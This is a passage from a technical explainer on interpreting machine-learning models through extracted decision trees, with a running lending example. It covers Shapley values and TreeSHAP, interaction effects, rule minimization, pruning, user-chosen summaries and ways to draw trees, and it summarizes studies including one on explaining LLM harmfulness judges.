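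In five of the seven trees, the affected students were the 27% with low grades in another class (below 8.5 points). A developer could not have identified this group from a single importance score for gender. Bastani and colleagues suggest that, once the group is known, a developer could train a better model for it.

The 0.77 is the largest subgroup effect across the seven trees, and the smallest was 0.44, so it probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. It is also a conditional difference, so a school worried about bias could take the low-scoring students, switch only the gender entry and run the forest again to see how gender alone changes the predictions.

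### Diagnoses that stood in for a doctor's visit

For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree extracted from the diabetes forest checked for a series of other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. Oddly, it classified patients with any of these diagnoses as low risk and patients with none of them as high risk. Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern, at a statistically significant level, in both the forest and the patient records.

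They showed the tree to a physician, who knew of no link between these diagnoses and diabetes but suggested an explanation. A patient with a diagnosis has probably seen a doctor in the past year, and the doctor may have recommended ways to lower their risk of diabetes. A patient with no diagnoses may not know about the risk. The records fit this account. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, diabetes was significantly more common in those with no previous visit than in those with one, although one would expect people who visit doctors to be sicker.

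If the physician is right, a clinic that relied on the forest could do harm by no longer offering preventive care to patients whose risk is low only because they have been getting it.

A ranking of features would not have exposed this problem. None of the diagnoses in that part of the tree was among the forest's top 40 by relative influence, a standard score that adds up each feature's contribution across all the trees in a forest. Abdominal pain, for example, has a correlation of +0.008 with high risk among all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. A score averaged over all patients does not show this change of sign.

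The case shouldn't carry too much weight. A correlation of −0.098 is weak, the physician's explanation is plausible but unproven, and the forest predicted the real diagnoses poorly, with an F<sub>1</sub> score of 0.24. The tree prompted a question that the analysts would not otherwise have asked, which a physician and the records then helped to answer.

The same study found that, among patients under 48 with high cholesterol, the classifier predicted higher risk for the younger ones, although risk normally rises with age. Perhaps high cholesterol is more alarming in a young person because it is rarer, or perhaps doctors press older patients harder to take precautions. A single number for the effect of age would combine this decrease with the usual increase. For a feature like age, the analyst should calculate an effect at each threshold, or plot the average output across the whole range.

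### Dividing up a single decision

Group effects are of little use to an applicant who asks about her own case. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide one output among the features. Imagine revealing an applicant's features one at a time and noting how each one changes the expected output. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders. With n features, this comes to

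$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

where v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known.

The applicant from earlier has a high income, no stable job, a guarantor and no default. Before the analyst knows any of her features, her chance of approval is 41.2%. If the analyst reveals them in the order of the income-first tree, her chance changes to 66.4%, then 16%, 80% and 100%. In the order of the guarantor-first tree, it rises to 86% and then 100%, after which her income and job make no difference. Each column below adds up to 0.588, the difference between 41.2% and 100%.

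| Feature | In the order of the income-first tree | In the order of the guarantor-first tree | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | +0.252 | 0 | +0.088 |
| No stable job | −0.504 | 0 | −0.180 |
| Guarantor | +0.640 | +0.448 | +0.580 |
| No default | +0.200 | +0.140 | +0.100 |

Some software gives credit in path order, as in the first two columns. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explainable AI for Trees* that this method is strongly biased by depth. When a model requires several features at once, they should get equal credit, but the ones near the leaves get much more. Averaging over all orders removes the bias.

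Her income still gets +0.088, even though the guarantor and the clean record were enough for approval. This is because a Shapley value measures how far a fact moves the expectation on average, not whether the fact was necessary for the decision.

The formula runs over every subset of the features. There are 16 subsets for the lender but more than 10<sup>115</sup> for the diabetes forest's 384 features. Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes exact values on trees in a reasonable time. It works because a tree is a sum of rules, one per leaf, and each rule involves only the features on its path.

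For example, the leaf for high income, no stable job, a guarantor and no default holds 3.2% of applicants, so it adds 0.032 to the expected output when nothing is known about the applicant. Learning that an applicant has a high income doubles this contribution, because half of all applicants have one. Learning that she has no stable job multiplies it by 2.5, that she has a guarantor by 5, and that she has no default by 1.25. All four facts together bring it to 1. If any fact contradicts the path to the leaf, the contribution drops to zero.

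The program therefore only has to track a few multipliers per leaf. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the running time for one tree as proportional to the number of leaves times the square of the depth. That is about 100,000 steps for a tree with 1,000 leaves and a depth of 10.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) note in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that analysts often train trees to imitate another model so that they can run TreeSHAP on them. But the values are exact only for the tree. Liu and colleagues warn that approximating the model with a tree introduces errors, so a surprising value needs checking on the original model.

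### When equivalent trees get different values

The most widely used version of TreeSHAP, called path-dependent, has a weakness that matters for extracted trees. When a test uses an unknown feature, this version averages the two branches below the test, weighting each branch by the proportion of training inputs that followed it. The interventional version instead averages over a background sample of real inputs. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

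They disagree in the population where nobody with a default has a guarantor. In the income-first tree, everyone who reaches a default test has a guarantor and therefore no default. If the branch proportions come from these applicants, the "no default" branch has a proportion of 100%. Learning that our applicant has no default then doesn't change the expected prediction, so path-dependent TreeSHAP gives her clean record a value of zero.

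A third tree tests for a default at the root, then for a guarantor, and then for income and job where needed. It has the same outputs for every applicant, but path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the clean record +0.104. Interventional TreeSHAP gives +0.085 for both trees.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), by researchers at the lender Discover Financial Services, presents two trees that compute the same function, but path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks their features differently. This could affect applicants, because US law requires lenders to tell people the main factors behind a refusal, and those factors should not depend on how a program arranged the tree's tests.

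The problem is common in practice. On 96 datasets, Liu and colleagues compared a path-dependent method with their own, which computes the interventional averages exactly on the background data. In 33 of the datasets, at least one leading effect differed by more than 30%. The interventional approach also produces errors when it uses too little data, though fewer. Differences that large appeared in 18 datasets with 50 background inputs and in nine with 100.

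People still use path-dependent TreeSHAP mainly because it is fast. There is also a reasonable case for using values that reflect how features vary together in the data when the aim is to learn about the world rather than the model, but path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't reliably produce such values. The interventional version is the better choice for an extracted tree because the aim is to learn about the model.

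### Finding interactions

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. At the lender, a stable job raises the approval rate by 84 points for people with a high income and has no effect for anyone else, because the first route to approval requires both. A guarantor raises the rate by 80 points for people with a low income but only 32 points for people with a high income, many of whom qualify without one. To measure each interaction, the analyst subtracts the effect at low income from the effect at high income, which gives +84 points for income and job and −48 for income and guarantor.

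The tree's layout can suggest which features interact. Hall treats features directly above or below one another in a surrogate tree as candidates for interactions. Wettenstein and colleagues proved that a leaf contributes to an interaction only if all the features involved are on its path. So two features that never share a path cannot interact in the tree.

Two features can appear on the same path without interacting. Suppose a model adds 10 points to a credit score for a high income and 5 points for a stable job. A tree must test both features on every path to reproduce the four possible scores, but a stable job adds 5 points whatever the income.

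The plots that Hall recommends reading alongside the tree help check the candidates. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output as the analyst sets one feature to each possible value for every input. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows the model's output for a single input as that feature changes. If the ICE curves differ in shape from the average curve, the feature probably interacts with another feature.

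He tried this on a model that predicts credit-card default. On average, the predicted risk jumped once a customer's latest payment was two months late, but it didn't jump for the customers with the lowest and highest predicted risk. These differences in the plots revealed an interaction, and a three-level surrogate tree helped identify features that might explain the low-risk group. The tree's lowest predictions were for customers who had paid on time and whose second most recent payment was at least 4,747.5 Taiwan dollars, so payment size may interact with lateness.

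A feature's Shapley value combines its own effect with a share of every interaction that involves it, so the interactions can't be seen separately. Our applicant's income has an effect of +0.252 on its own, but its Shapley value is only +0.088 once those shares are added. Lundberg and colleagues therefore proposed SHAP interaction values, which give each pair of features its own value and each feature a separate main effect.

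Lundberg and colleagues used Shapley interaction values on a model of mortality risk built from the records of 14,407 people. The ordinary Shapley values showed little more than that being male always raised the predicted risk. The interaction values for age and sex showed that the gap in predicted risk between men and women changed with age and was widest at about 60. Lundberg and colleagues thought heart disease in men around that age was a plausible cause. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) extends the idea to models that aren't trees by fitting trees to them and extracting the interaction values from the fitted trees.

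### What averages hide

A feature with an average effect near zero can matter little to almost everyone but a great deal to a few people, or it can matter little to anyone. In the mortality model, some medical measurements had low average importance but a very large effect on the few people whose results were far out of range. Lundberg and colleagues found these cases by plotting a dot for every person instead of a bar for the average.

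Averaging can hide opposite effects just as easily. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals, in which the time of day has a different effect on working days than on days off. The average curve hides this difference, a problem researchers call aggregation bias.

An extracted tree groups inputs by output, so a feature's effect may vary within a group. One remedy is to grow a second tree for that feature. *REPID* (2022) uses such a tree to divide the data into regions where the feature has a similar effect, and draws a separate curve for each region.

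The software package *fmeffects* (2023) does the same for a change of fixed size. In one example, the effect of a 5-degree rise in temperature had a standard deviation of 611 across inputs. After the program divided the inputs into two subgroups, the standard deviation fell to 437 in one and 355 in the other, so the effects still varied a lot around each subgroup's average. The user chooses the number of subgroups, which involves a trade-off between accuracy and size.

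For the lender, the analyst would sample applicants, run the model on each one with and without a default, and record the change in its output. The change is −1 for 14% of them and 0 for the rest. A tree trained on these changes needs only three splits, which test for a guarantor, then a high income, then a stable job. A default matters only for applicants who have a guarantor but lack either a high income or a stable job, and the analyst can read this from a tree half the size of the original.

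## Rewriting the tree in a shorter form

The lender's tree has six splits, but one sentence can describe everything it does. Some of a tree's length comes from the tree format rather than the model, and an analyst can remove it without changing any output. Shortening the tree further changes the output for some inputs, and the analyst should know which ones.

### Removing repetition

The analyst can delete a test if earlier tests on the same path already determine its result. For example, if a path has established that income is above 50,000, a later test for income above 30,000 is always true. Extraction programs rarely create such tests, because their gain is zero, but people often do when they edit a tree by hand.

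Splits whose two leaves give the same output are more common. A program that chooses splits by gain may separate a group with a 60% approval rate from one with a 90% rate and label both leaves "approve". Replacing the split with a single leaf changes no output, but it hides that the tree is less reliable for the first group, so the analyst should write down both rates before making the replacement.

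Merging identical subtrees usually shortens the tree the most. The program works upwards from the leaves. Two nodes are identical if they test the same feature, their "yes" branches lead to the same place and so do their "no" branches. In the lender's tree, the two default tests are identical, so the program keeps one and redirects the other's incoming branch to it. That makes the two guarantor tests identical, so the program merges them too. The result is a decision graph, in which branches can rejoin. It has four splits: income, job, guarantor and default.

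With more routes to approval, the saving grows quickly. The 2,046-split tree for ten routes becomes a graph of only 20 splits.

However, merging works only on identical subtrees. If one subtree tests for debts above 4,980 and the other for debts above 5,010, the program leaves both in place. An analyst who treats the two thresholds as equal will get a smaller graph, but has to measure its fidelity again. Merging also misses subtrees that do the same thing in a different order, such as when one tests for a default before a guarantor and the other tests for the guarantor first.

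### Minimizing the logic

Rules avoid the problem of order. Each path to an approving leaf is a rule, and the tree approves anyone who satisfies at least one rule. The lender's tree has three such rules, with nine conditions in total. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) shortens such rules with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a method from the 1950s.

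The algorithm starts from every kind of input that the tree approves, which for the lender is seven of the 16 kinds of applicant. It looks for pairs that differ in only one feature and drops that feature. For example, the tree approves applicants who have all of income, job and guarantor whether or not they have a default, so the default doesn't matter for them. The algorithm repeats this until nothing more can go, and then picks the smallest set of the remaining rules that covers all seven kinds. Two rules are left:

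- Approve if income is high and the job is stable.
- Approve if there is a guarantor and no previous default.

Applying the same procedure to the paths that end in denial gives four rules with two conditions each, because a denied applicant must fail both routes and can fail each in two ways.

The income-first and guarantor-first trees both reduce to these rules, which don't depend on the arbitrary order of the splits. That order accounts for much of the apparent variety among trees. McTavish and colleagues collected about 670 trees that did almost as well as the best one on a dataset about who accepts shop coupons, and found only about 55 different functions among them. Rules also help when a fact is missing. If an applicant's income is unknown, the income-first tree can't be followed past its root, but the second rule still approves her if she has a guarantor and no default.

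The shortest set of rules can leave out a valid reason, though. Suppose another lender requires a stable job from people with a high income and a guarantor from everyone else. Two rules describe this policy completely. But an applicant with both a stable job and a guarantor is approved whatever her income, and neither rule includes that reason. A reader who wants all such reasons, called sufficient reasons in logic, needs a longer list.

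Finding the shortest rules is hard in general. The algorithm begins by listing kinds of input, and 40 yes/no tests allow more than a trillion. Every threshold on a continuous feature counts as a separate test. The list of rules that cannot be shortened can also grow exponentially. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) proved in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* that this happens even for some trees. Choosing the smallest set from that list is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev put the practical limit at a few tens of variables.

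A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty. To show that a shorter set of rules exists, someone has to find a candidate and then show that it agrees with the original on every possible input. Even this second step is hard, so computer scientists place the problem one level above NP.

An analyst does not need the shortest version. A set of conditions guarantees approval if it contradicts every path that ends in denial, which is quick to check. For example, one approving path requires high income, no stable job, a guarantor and no default. All four denying paths require either no guarantor or a default, so having a guarantor and no default contradicts every one of them, and the income and job conditions can be removed. The same check removes "low income" from the third approving path. That leaves two copies of the same rule, and deleting one gives the minimal set. On a larger tree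 the result may not be the shortest possible, but the number of checks grows only with the number of conditions, and each check needs one pass over the leaves.

Simplifying individual cases before looking for general rules can also help. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) did this in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* for networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. They found a minimal set of facts that fixed the network's output for each item, then trained shallow trees on those sets and read the rules from the trees. They got up to 83.8% fewer rules than an earlier method.

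Some functions have no short set of rules. If a model approves applicants who have an odd number of ten features, every rule must mention all ten, and there are 512 rules. A decision graph needs only 19 splits, because it only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. Both forms are therefore worth trying. But a complex model may have no short exact description in either form. Zhou and Hu (2023) conclude in *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* that a stand-in for such a model will be either a poor approximation or too large to interpret easily.

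### Pruning

Pruning shortens a tree by accepting some changes in its output. In cost-complexity pruning, the usual method for CART trees, the analyst sets a price α for each leaf, and the program looks for the pruned tree with the lowest value of

$$\text{disagreement with the model} + \alpha \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

Replacing the lender's default test on the high-income side with "approve" removes one leaf and lowers fidelity by 0.8 percentage points. Doing the same on the low-income side lowers it by 2 points. With a penalty of 2.2 points per leaf, the program makes both replacements and stops.

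The pruned tree approves anyone who has a guarantor, or a high income and a stable job. It has four splits and a fidelity of 97.2%, meaning it gives the same output as the original tree for 97.2% of applicants. But it leaves out defaults, which decide the outcome for 14% of applicants. Someone with a default who relied on this tree could find a guarantor, apply and be turned down.

Merging first would have prevented this. In the decision graph, the default test is a single node, and replacing it loses the full 2.8 points while saving only one split. With the same penalty per split, the test stays. Duplicated tests make a feature look less important than it is, because each copy handles only some of the cases.

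Limiting the depth is cruder because it removes tests based on their position in the tree. A limit of three tests per path gives the lender's five-split tree from earlier, which tests for a default only at low incomes. A limit of two gives the earlier three-split tree, which doesn't test for a default at all.

| Form | Size | Applicants whose output changes | Mentions defaults? |
|---|---|---|---|
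| Original tree | 6 splits | none | yes |
| Merged graph | 4 splits | none | yes |
| Minimized rules | 2 rules | none | yes |
| At most three tests per path | 5 splits | 0.8% | only for low incomes |
| Both default tests replaced | 4 splits | 2.8% | no |
| At most two tests per path | 3 splits | 5.2% | no |

C4.5rules, a companion program to C4.5, turns each path into a rule, then drops a condition if doing so doesn't raise a cautious estimate of the rule's error rate. With enough samples from the lender, it would find the same two rules as exact minimization. But it tests each condition on a sample, so a rule may have exceptions that the sample didn't contain. The shortened rules can also overlap and contradict one another, so the program puts them in order. It also adds a default output for inputs that no rule covers.

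*Optimal Decision Tree Pruning Revisited* (Harviainen, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) showed that a program can find the best pruning in reasonable time if it may only replace subtrees with leaves. If it may also move a subtree up to replace the node above it, the problem becomes NP-complete, so practical programs that do this rely on rules of thumb.

### Pruning a tree that controls an agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and its policy is the function that selects its action in each state. A tree extracted from a policy can select actions in place of the policy, so researchers can prune the tree and measure how well it still performs. Ringer and Tokic (2026) did this in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, using ten agents trained on simulated control tasks. They recorded each neural network's input states and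 output actions, and trained a tree with up to 1,024 leaves on these pairs. The table gives the average return, or total reward per attempt, for six of the agents before pruning.

| Task | Neural network | Extracted tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming | 355 | 355 |
| Landing a spacecraft, on/off engines | 149 | 233 |
| Landing a spacecraft, variable engines | 262 | 236 |
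| Running on two legs (half-cheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |

They compared three ways of pruning. One limits the depth, and another prunes subtrees where nearly all the recorded actions are the same. Their own method, DACP, runs the policy and counts how often it visits each node. It removes a batch of the least visited nodes and runs the pruned policy again. If the return has fallen too far, it splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately, until it has isolated the nodes whose removal lowers the return too much. After each round of pruning, every method also merges neighbouring leaves that choose the same action.

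DACP did best on most of the tasks. For the spacecraft with variable engines, it cut the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 while the average return fell from 236.5 to 206.4. An intermediate tree with 116 leaves averaged only 137.9. Returns varied widely around these averages, by about 90 points in either direction for the 32-leaf tree, so small differences in average return between tree sizes mean little. On most tasks, the return dropped sharply below a certain tree size.

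However, return doesn't measure fidelity to the original network. In the on/off landing task, the tree did much better than the network it came from, so the two must have behaved somewhat differently. A pruned tree that performs well shows that a simple policy is enough for the task, but the original agent may be doing something else. Pruning by visit count also makes a branch for a rare emergency one of the first candidates for removal. The branch survives only if the emergency comes up in the test runs and affects the return enough. Ringer and Tokic used the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and left tests with people to future work.

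### Letting the user choose the features

A reader often has a particular feature in mind, and a short summary organized around that feature may be more useful than the shortest one overall. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, built such summaries with a method called MUSE. It produces rules on two levels. The outer conditions divide the inputs into groups, and the inner rules describe what the model does within each group. The user can name the features for the outer conditions. For a loan officer who asks about guarantors, a summary of the lender's model in this form would be:

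- **With a guarantor:** approve if there is no previous default. Also approve if income is high and the job is stable.
- **Without a guarantor:** approve if income is high and the job is stable.

MUSE works from the model's outputs and doesn't need a tree. It collects combinations of conditions that hold for at least 1% of the data, then searches for a set of rules that agrees with the model, covers most inputs, has few conditions and rarely applies two rules to the same input. In the experiments, a set could have at most 20 rules and five groups. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so MUSE uses a search whose result is guaranteed to reach at least about a fifth of the best possible score. On three datasets of personal records, *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020) measured MUSE's fidelity to a neural network at 83% to 88%.

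Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the summaries on people, using a neural network that predicts depression. Each of 33 participants saw one of three kinds of rules and answered five questions, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labelled healthy. Another 11 people answered the same questions with a MUSE summary organized around the features in each question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
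|---|---|---|
| MUSE, organized around the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Interpretable decision sets (unordered rules) | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian decision lists (rules in a fixed order) | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

If the 33 people were divided evenly, each group gave about 55 answers, so the gap between MUSE and the decision sets is about three answers. The differences in time are more convincing. The study took its correct answers from the displayed rules instead of the network, so it tested how well people could read a summary, not how well they understood the model. The researchers had also already matched the customized summaries to the questions, whereas a real user has to know which features to ask about.

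Control over the features can also be used to mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani generated their misleading bail explanations with a modified version of MUSE that could keep chosen features out of the conditions and reward the use of others that the law students considered relevant.

### Merging rules about text

Rules about text are harder to merge, because two conditions can mean nearly the same thing in different words. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, which studies language models that judge whether a text is harmful. They first explain individual decisions, such as when one judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. A second language model lists concepts for and against the decision, and another method finds the words that influenced the judge most. A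 verifier, also a language model, keeps only the concepts that those words support. For the fish question, the resulting rule is that the text is harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and genuine inquiry.

Their method GloVE then combines many such rules into one account of the judge. It groups concepts with similar meanings and prompts a language model for several possible labels for each group. A program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept implies each label. GloVE picks the label that the most concepts imply and merges only those concepts into it. It keeps the links between "because" and "despite" and repeats the process until the list is short.

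Removing the check on labels often lowers fidelity a great deal. For a judge called Granite Guardian, fidelity fell from 99% to zero on one set of dangerous prompts and from 88% to 5% on another. In a few cases, though, fidelity was higher without the check.

Across seven datasets, GloVE's final rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of texts, and with a second judge, LlamaGuard, on 57% to 97%. The comparison method, GELPE, builds a decision tree from important words. Its agreement rate was never higher than GloVE's for Granite Guardian, but it was higher on five of the seven datasets for LlamaGuard. On two of those five, GELPE's F<sub>1</sub> scores were 0.28 and 0.08, against 0.67 and 0.66 for GloVE, so it agreed with LlamaGuard mostly on texts that received the more common output.

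Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules. Eighteen of the researchers' coworkers each saw one method's rules and predicted a judge's decision on ten prompts. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's 58%, which is not a significant difference and not far above guessing. The prompts came from a dataset on which GloVE's rules matched the two judges only 74% and 60% of the time, so even someone who applied the rules perfectly would have made many mistakes.

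### Listing the exceptions

The main objection to short summaries is that they hide rare cases. With MUSE's 1% threshold, a diagnosis shared by 0.5% of patients can't appear in a summary, even if it determines the output for all of them. The 2020 study of confident itemsets proposes choosing conditions by how strongly they are associated with an output instead of by how common they are, which allows some rare ones to be included. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues more broadly that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust any of them.

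That objection from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* is strongest when the reader doesn't know which tenth is wrong. An analyst who still has the full tree can find out, by comparing it with the short version leaf by leaf. Every leaf where the outputs differ is an exception, and the share of inputs that reach it is its size. For the lender's pruned tree, the two default leaves combine into one exception:

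| Short rule | Applicants it covers | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| High income and stable job: approve | 30% | none |
| Otherwise, guarantor: approve | 14% | deny those with a previous default (2.8% of all applicants, a fifth of this row) |
| Otherwise: deny | 56% | none |

Both percentages in the second row are useful. The exception affects only 2.8% of all applicants, but an applicant relying on a guarantor needs to know that the rule fails for one person in five.

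A large tree may have hundreds of exceptions. The analyst can list the ones that cover the most cases and give the total share of cases covered by the rest, so that readers know how much is missing. A rare exception that denies someone urgent treatment should still be listed before a common one that changes little.

The analyst can't tell from the full tree alone where its predictions differ from the model's, but can find out by running both on new inputs and training a small tree to predict where they differ. This also works for summaries that weren't made from a full tree, such as MUSE's. The small tree should be able to use every feature, including any that the summary leaves out. Otherwise the list of exceptions could look as harmless as the misleading bail explanations did.

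## Drawing the tree so that patterns show

A tree that can't be shortened much may still be easier to use if the analyst draws it well, because people find a wide band or a gap in a column much faster than they can read a hundred conditions. The right drawing depends on what the viewer is looking for, because no single drawing works well for all four of the usual goals: finding the large groups of inputs, every place where one feature acts, branches that resemble each other, and places where the tree and the model disagree.

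### Branches as wide as their groups

A tree is usually drawn as a node-link diagram, in which each test is a node joined by lines to the tests that follow. The diagram shows the order of the tests but draws every branch alike, so the lender's leaf with 40% of applicants looks no more important than the one with 0.8%. BaobabView, a tool from 2011, draws the branches as coloured bands with widths proportional to the number of cases that follow them. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues, 2025) describes such flows as the dominant way to draw a single decision tree.

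If the trunk of the lender's tree is 10 cm wide, it splits at the income test into two 5 cm bands. On the high-income side, 3 cm go straight to approval and 2 cm continue to the guarantor test. On the low-income side, 4 cm end in denial because there is no guarantor, and 1 cm continues to the default test. A viewer can see immediately that 7 of the 10 cm end after two tests. But the band of high-income applicants who reach a default test is only 4 mm wide, and the strip of those denied there is 0.8 mm wide.

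Flows therefore show large groups clearly but make rare ones hard to find, especially in larger trees. A tree with 353 nodes has 177 leaves, so with a trunk of the same width, the average leaf gets a strip less than 0.6 mm wide.

That is the size of the largest tree that *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019) reports for a credit risk dataset. The paper's tool is made for extracted trees and draws branches in proportion to the number of cases in them. Each node is a pie chart whose size shows the number of cases and whose segments show the mix of classes. Pointing at a node shows its fidelity, so a viewer can check where the tree and the model disagree. Clicking on a node collapses everything below it into a single leaf, and a bar shows how much overall fidelity remains. A slider prunes the whole tree to a chosen fidelity, and the viewer can open the branches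 again.

The credit-risk trees show how much a viewer can hide this way. The tree needed 353 nodes to imitate a nearest-neighbour model perfectly, but 111 were enough for 94% fidelity. The tree for a small neural network needed 325 nodes for perfect fidelity and 101 for 94.2%. The tool appears to measure fidelity on the same inputs it used to grow the tree, so fidelity would probably be lower for new applicants.

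Five people with experience in machine learning tried the tool. They practised on a small iris flower dataset, where they correctly answered all the questions about reading the rules, and then explored the credit-risk model for as long as they wanted. Two spent almost an hour on it and drew many conclusions about how features related to the model's output. One spotted many outliers in the pie charts. The trial suggests that experts can use the tool, but it doesn't show whether they learn more from it than from a plain list of rules, because nobody used a different drawing for comparison. Di Castro and Bertini called their evaluation preliminary and planned to compare the tree, the table and plain text in controlled experiments.

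### One column per feature

A node-link diagram is a poor way to find everything the tree does with one feature, because the tests on that feature may be scattered over many branches. Di Castro and Bertini's tool therefore has a second panel, a table with one row per leaf and one column per feature. Each cell contains a bar that shows which range of the feature's values the rule allows. The row also gives the rule's output, the number of cases it covers and its fidelity. In this form the lender's tree looks like this:

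| Income | Stable job | Guarantor | Previous default | Output | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | yes | | | approve | 30% |
| high | no | yes | no | approve | 3.2% |
| low | | yes | no | approve | 8% |
| high | no | yes | yes | deny | 0.8% |
| low | | yes | yes | deny | 2% |
| high | no | no | | deny | 16% |
| low | | no | | deny | 40% |

The column for previous defaults has four filled cells, all in rows with a guarantor, so a default can matter only for applicants who have a guarantor. The repeated subtree is also easy to see, because rows two and three differ only in income and job, as do rows four and five, and rows six and seven.

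The table is even more useful when the copies differ. In the lender's five-split tree, the row for high income, no stable job and a guarantor would have an empty cell under "previous default", while the low-income rows with a guarantor would have that cell filled. The row with the empty cell would have 80% fidelity and every other row 100%, so the viewer would know where to query the model.

The table loses the order of the tests. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, object that flat tables neglect the important information in that order. This loss matters less to someone studying a black-box model, because the model doesn't determine the order.

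A related problem affects "rule presence", one of the scores that Di Castro and Bertini's tool displays for each feature. This score is the share of the tree's splits that test the feature, so it depends partly on which tests are repeated in the tree. In the income-first tree, guarantor and default each account for a third of the splits, and income and job for a sixth each. In the equivalent guarantor-first tree, income and job account for a third each, and guarantor and default for a sixth each.

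Other tools use the same layout for more rules. RuleMatrix extracts an ordered list of rules from a black-box model, aligns their conditions by feature and adds a flow that shows how the data pass down the list. Explainable Matrix gives each rule in a random forest its own row. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2022), in *VisRuler*, think Explainable Matrix scales well, but Sondag and colleagues warn that the rows quickly become too small. A forest of 100 trees with 50 leaves each has 5,000 rules, more than an ordinary screen has rows of pixels. At that size, a viewer might still notice broad patterns but couldn't read individual rules.

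### Does alignment help?

Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, tested alignment in an experiment with 338 people recruited online. Participants read 18 rules over eight features, with at most three conditions per rule. Every feature had the value low, medium or high. The rules came from diabetes data, but the researchers renamed the features after minerals such as calcium and magnesium because people in a pilot study had guessed answers from what they knew about diabetes.

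Each participant saw one of four versions. One was an ordinary text list, in which a feature could appear anywhere in a line. The other three gave each feature its own column and showed the values as text, as coloured symbols or as both. For half of the questions, participants had to find the output from given conditions, for example the most common prediction for people with high calcium. For the other half, they had to find conditions from a given output, for example the most common magnesium value among rules that predict high risk.

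| Version with aligned features | Time saved, conditions to output | Time saved, output to conditions | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 18.4 seconds | 7.4 seconds | +3 and 0 |
| Coloured symbols | 19.4 seconds | 11.5 seconds | +2 and −2 |
| Both | 18.6 seconds | 9.9 seconds | +2 and +1 |

People took about 40 seconds per question of either kind with the ordinary list, so alignment nearly halved the time for the first kind. Adding the symbols made little further difference for the first kind but saved another few seconds on the second.

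The saving in time is convincing, because each group had more than 70 people and the researchers had registered their analysis in advance. The accuracy result is harder to interpret, because accuracy on the first kind of question was close to 100% in every group, which left hardly any room for improvement. The experiment also used flat lists of rules, and 18 rules is few compared with a tree of 177 leaves. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021), a longer paper on the same work, notes that lists of more than about 10 rules can be "surprisingly daunting to interpret", so the benefit may be larger for longer lists, but the experiment didn't test this.

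### SuRE: short rules in an aligned tree

SuRE, the tool that Yuan, Barr and colleagues built, tries to combine the columns of a table with the branches of a tree. It generates what they call hierarchical surrogate rules instead of drawing an ordinary extracted tree, because every path in such a tree has to start with the same test.

The program divides each numerical feature into a few ranges, by default low, medium and high. It labels the data with the black-box model's outputs and trains a random forest, usually of 100 trees, on the labeled data. It then follows every path down every tree to the first node that meets three limits set by the user: a minimum number of cases, a maximum number of conditions and a minimum fidelity. The conditions that lead to this node become a rule, and the program ignores everything below the node.

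This produces far too many rules, many of them about the same cases. The program picks the rule that covers the most cases, then the rule that covers the most of the remaining cases, and so on. It stops when no remaining rule covers a new case, or when the next rule would add less than 0.5%. Finally, it joins the chosen rules into a new tree, in which rules that begin with the same conditions share a branch. A node in this tree can have any number of branches.

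Stopping at the first acceptable node keeps the rules short, but it can hide a feature. Of the lender's applicants with a guarantor, 86% are approved. With a minimum fidelity of 85%, the program would record "guarantor: approve" in any tree of the forest that tests for a guarantor first, and would never reach the default test there. It would also choose this rule over the more precise version with "no default", because the shorter rule covers more of the remaining applicants. The final set would have four rules and, like the pruned tree from the previous section, would ignore defaults. With a minimum of 95%, the guarantor rule would no longer qualify, and the program would have to look further down the tree.

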